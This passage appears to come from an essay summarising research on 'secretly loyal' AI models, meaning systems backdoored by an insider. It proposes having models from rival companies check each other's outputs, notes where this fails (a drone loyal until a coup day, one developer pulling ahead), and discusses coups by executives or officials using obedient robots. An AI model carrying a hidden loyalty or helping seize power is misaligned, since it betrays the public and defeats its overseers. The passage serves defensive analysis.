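Rivals may be most useful because their models are different. If an insider had made Anthropic's model secretly loyal, OpenAI's and Google's probably would not share that loyalty, since the same person is unlikely to have got into all three companies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* proposes that a government give the same problem to models from several companies and have them check each other's answers. If one model has a hidden loyalty, the others should expose the discrepancy without anyone needing to see the suspect model's training data.

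This should work well for computer code, legal advice or a list of military targets, which a second model can examine before anyone acts on them. It would do less against a drone that behaved perfectly until the day of the coup, when people would need a way to disable it as well as a warning. The checking models must also be sound, so the research agenda advises governments to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the supplier of the system being tested.

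The essay argues that secret loyalties would be much less worrying if these checks were in place, unless one person could compromise every frontier developer or one company pulled far ahead. It adds that a company probably will pull ahead, because AI progress will accelerate, so the checks would stop working just as models became most dangerous.

Forethought thinks a coup would be significantly more likely with a single developer, but that executives and senior officials would still pose a serious risk with several equal ones. Rival developers restrain each other's executives more than they restrain officials. Three companies' models might all classify a president's order as illegal, but robots built to obey the president over the law would still carry it out.
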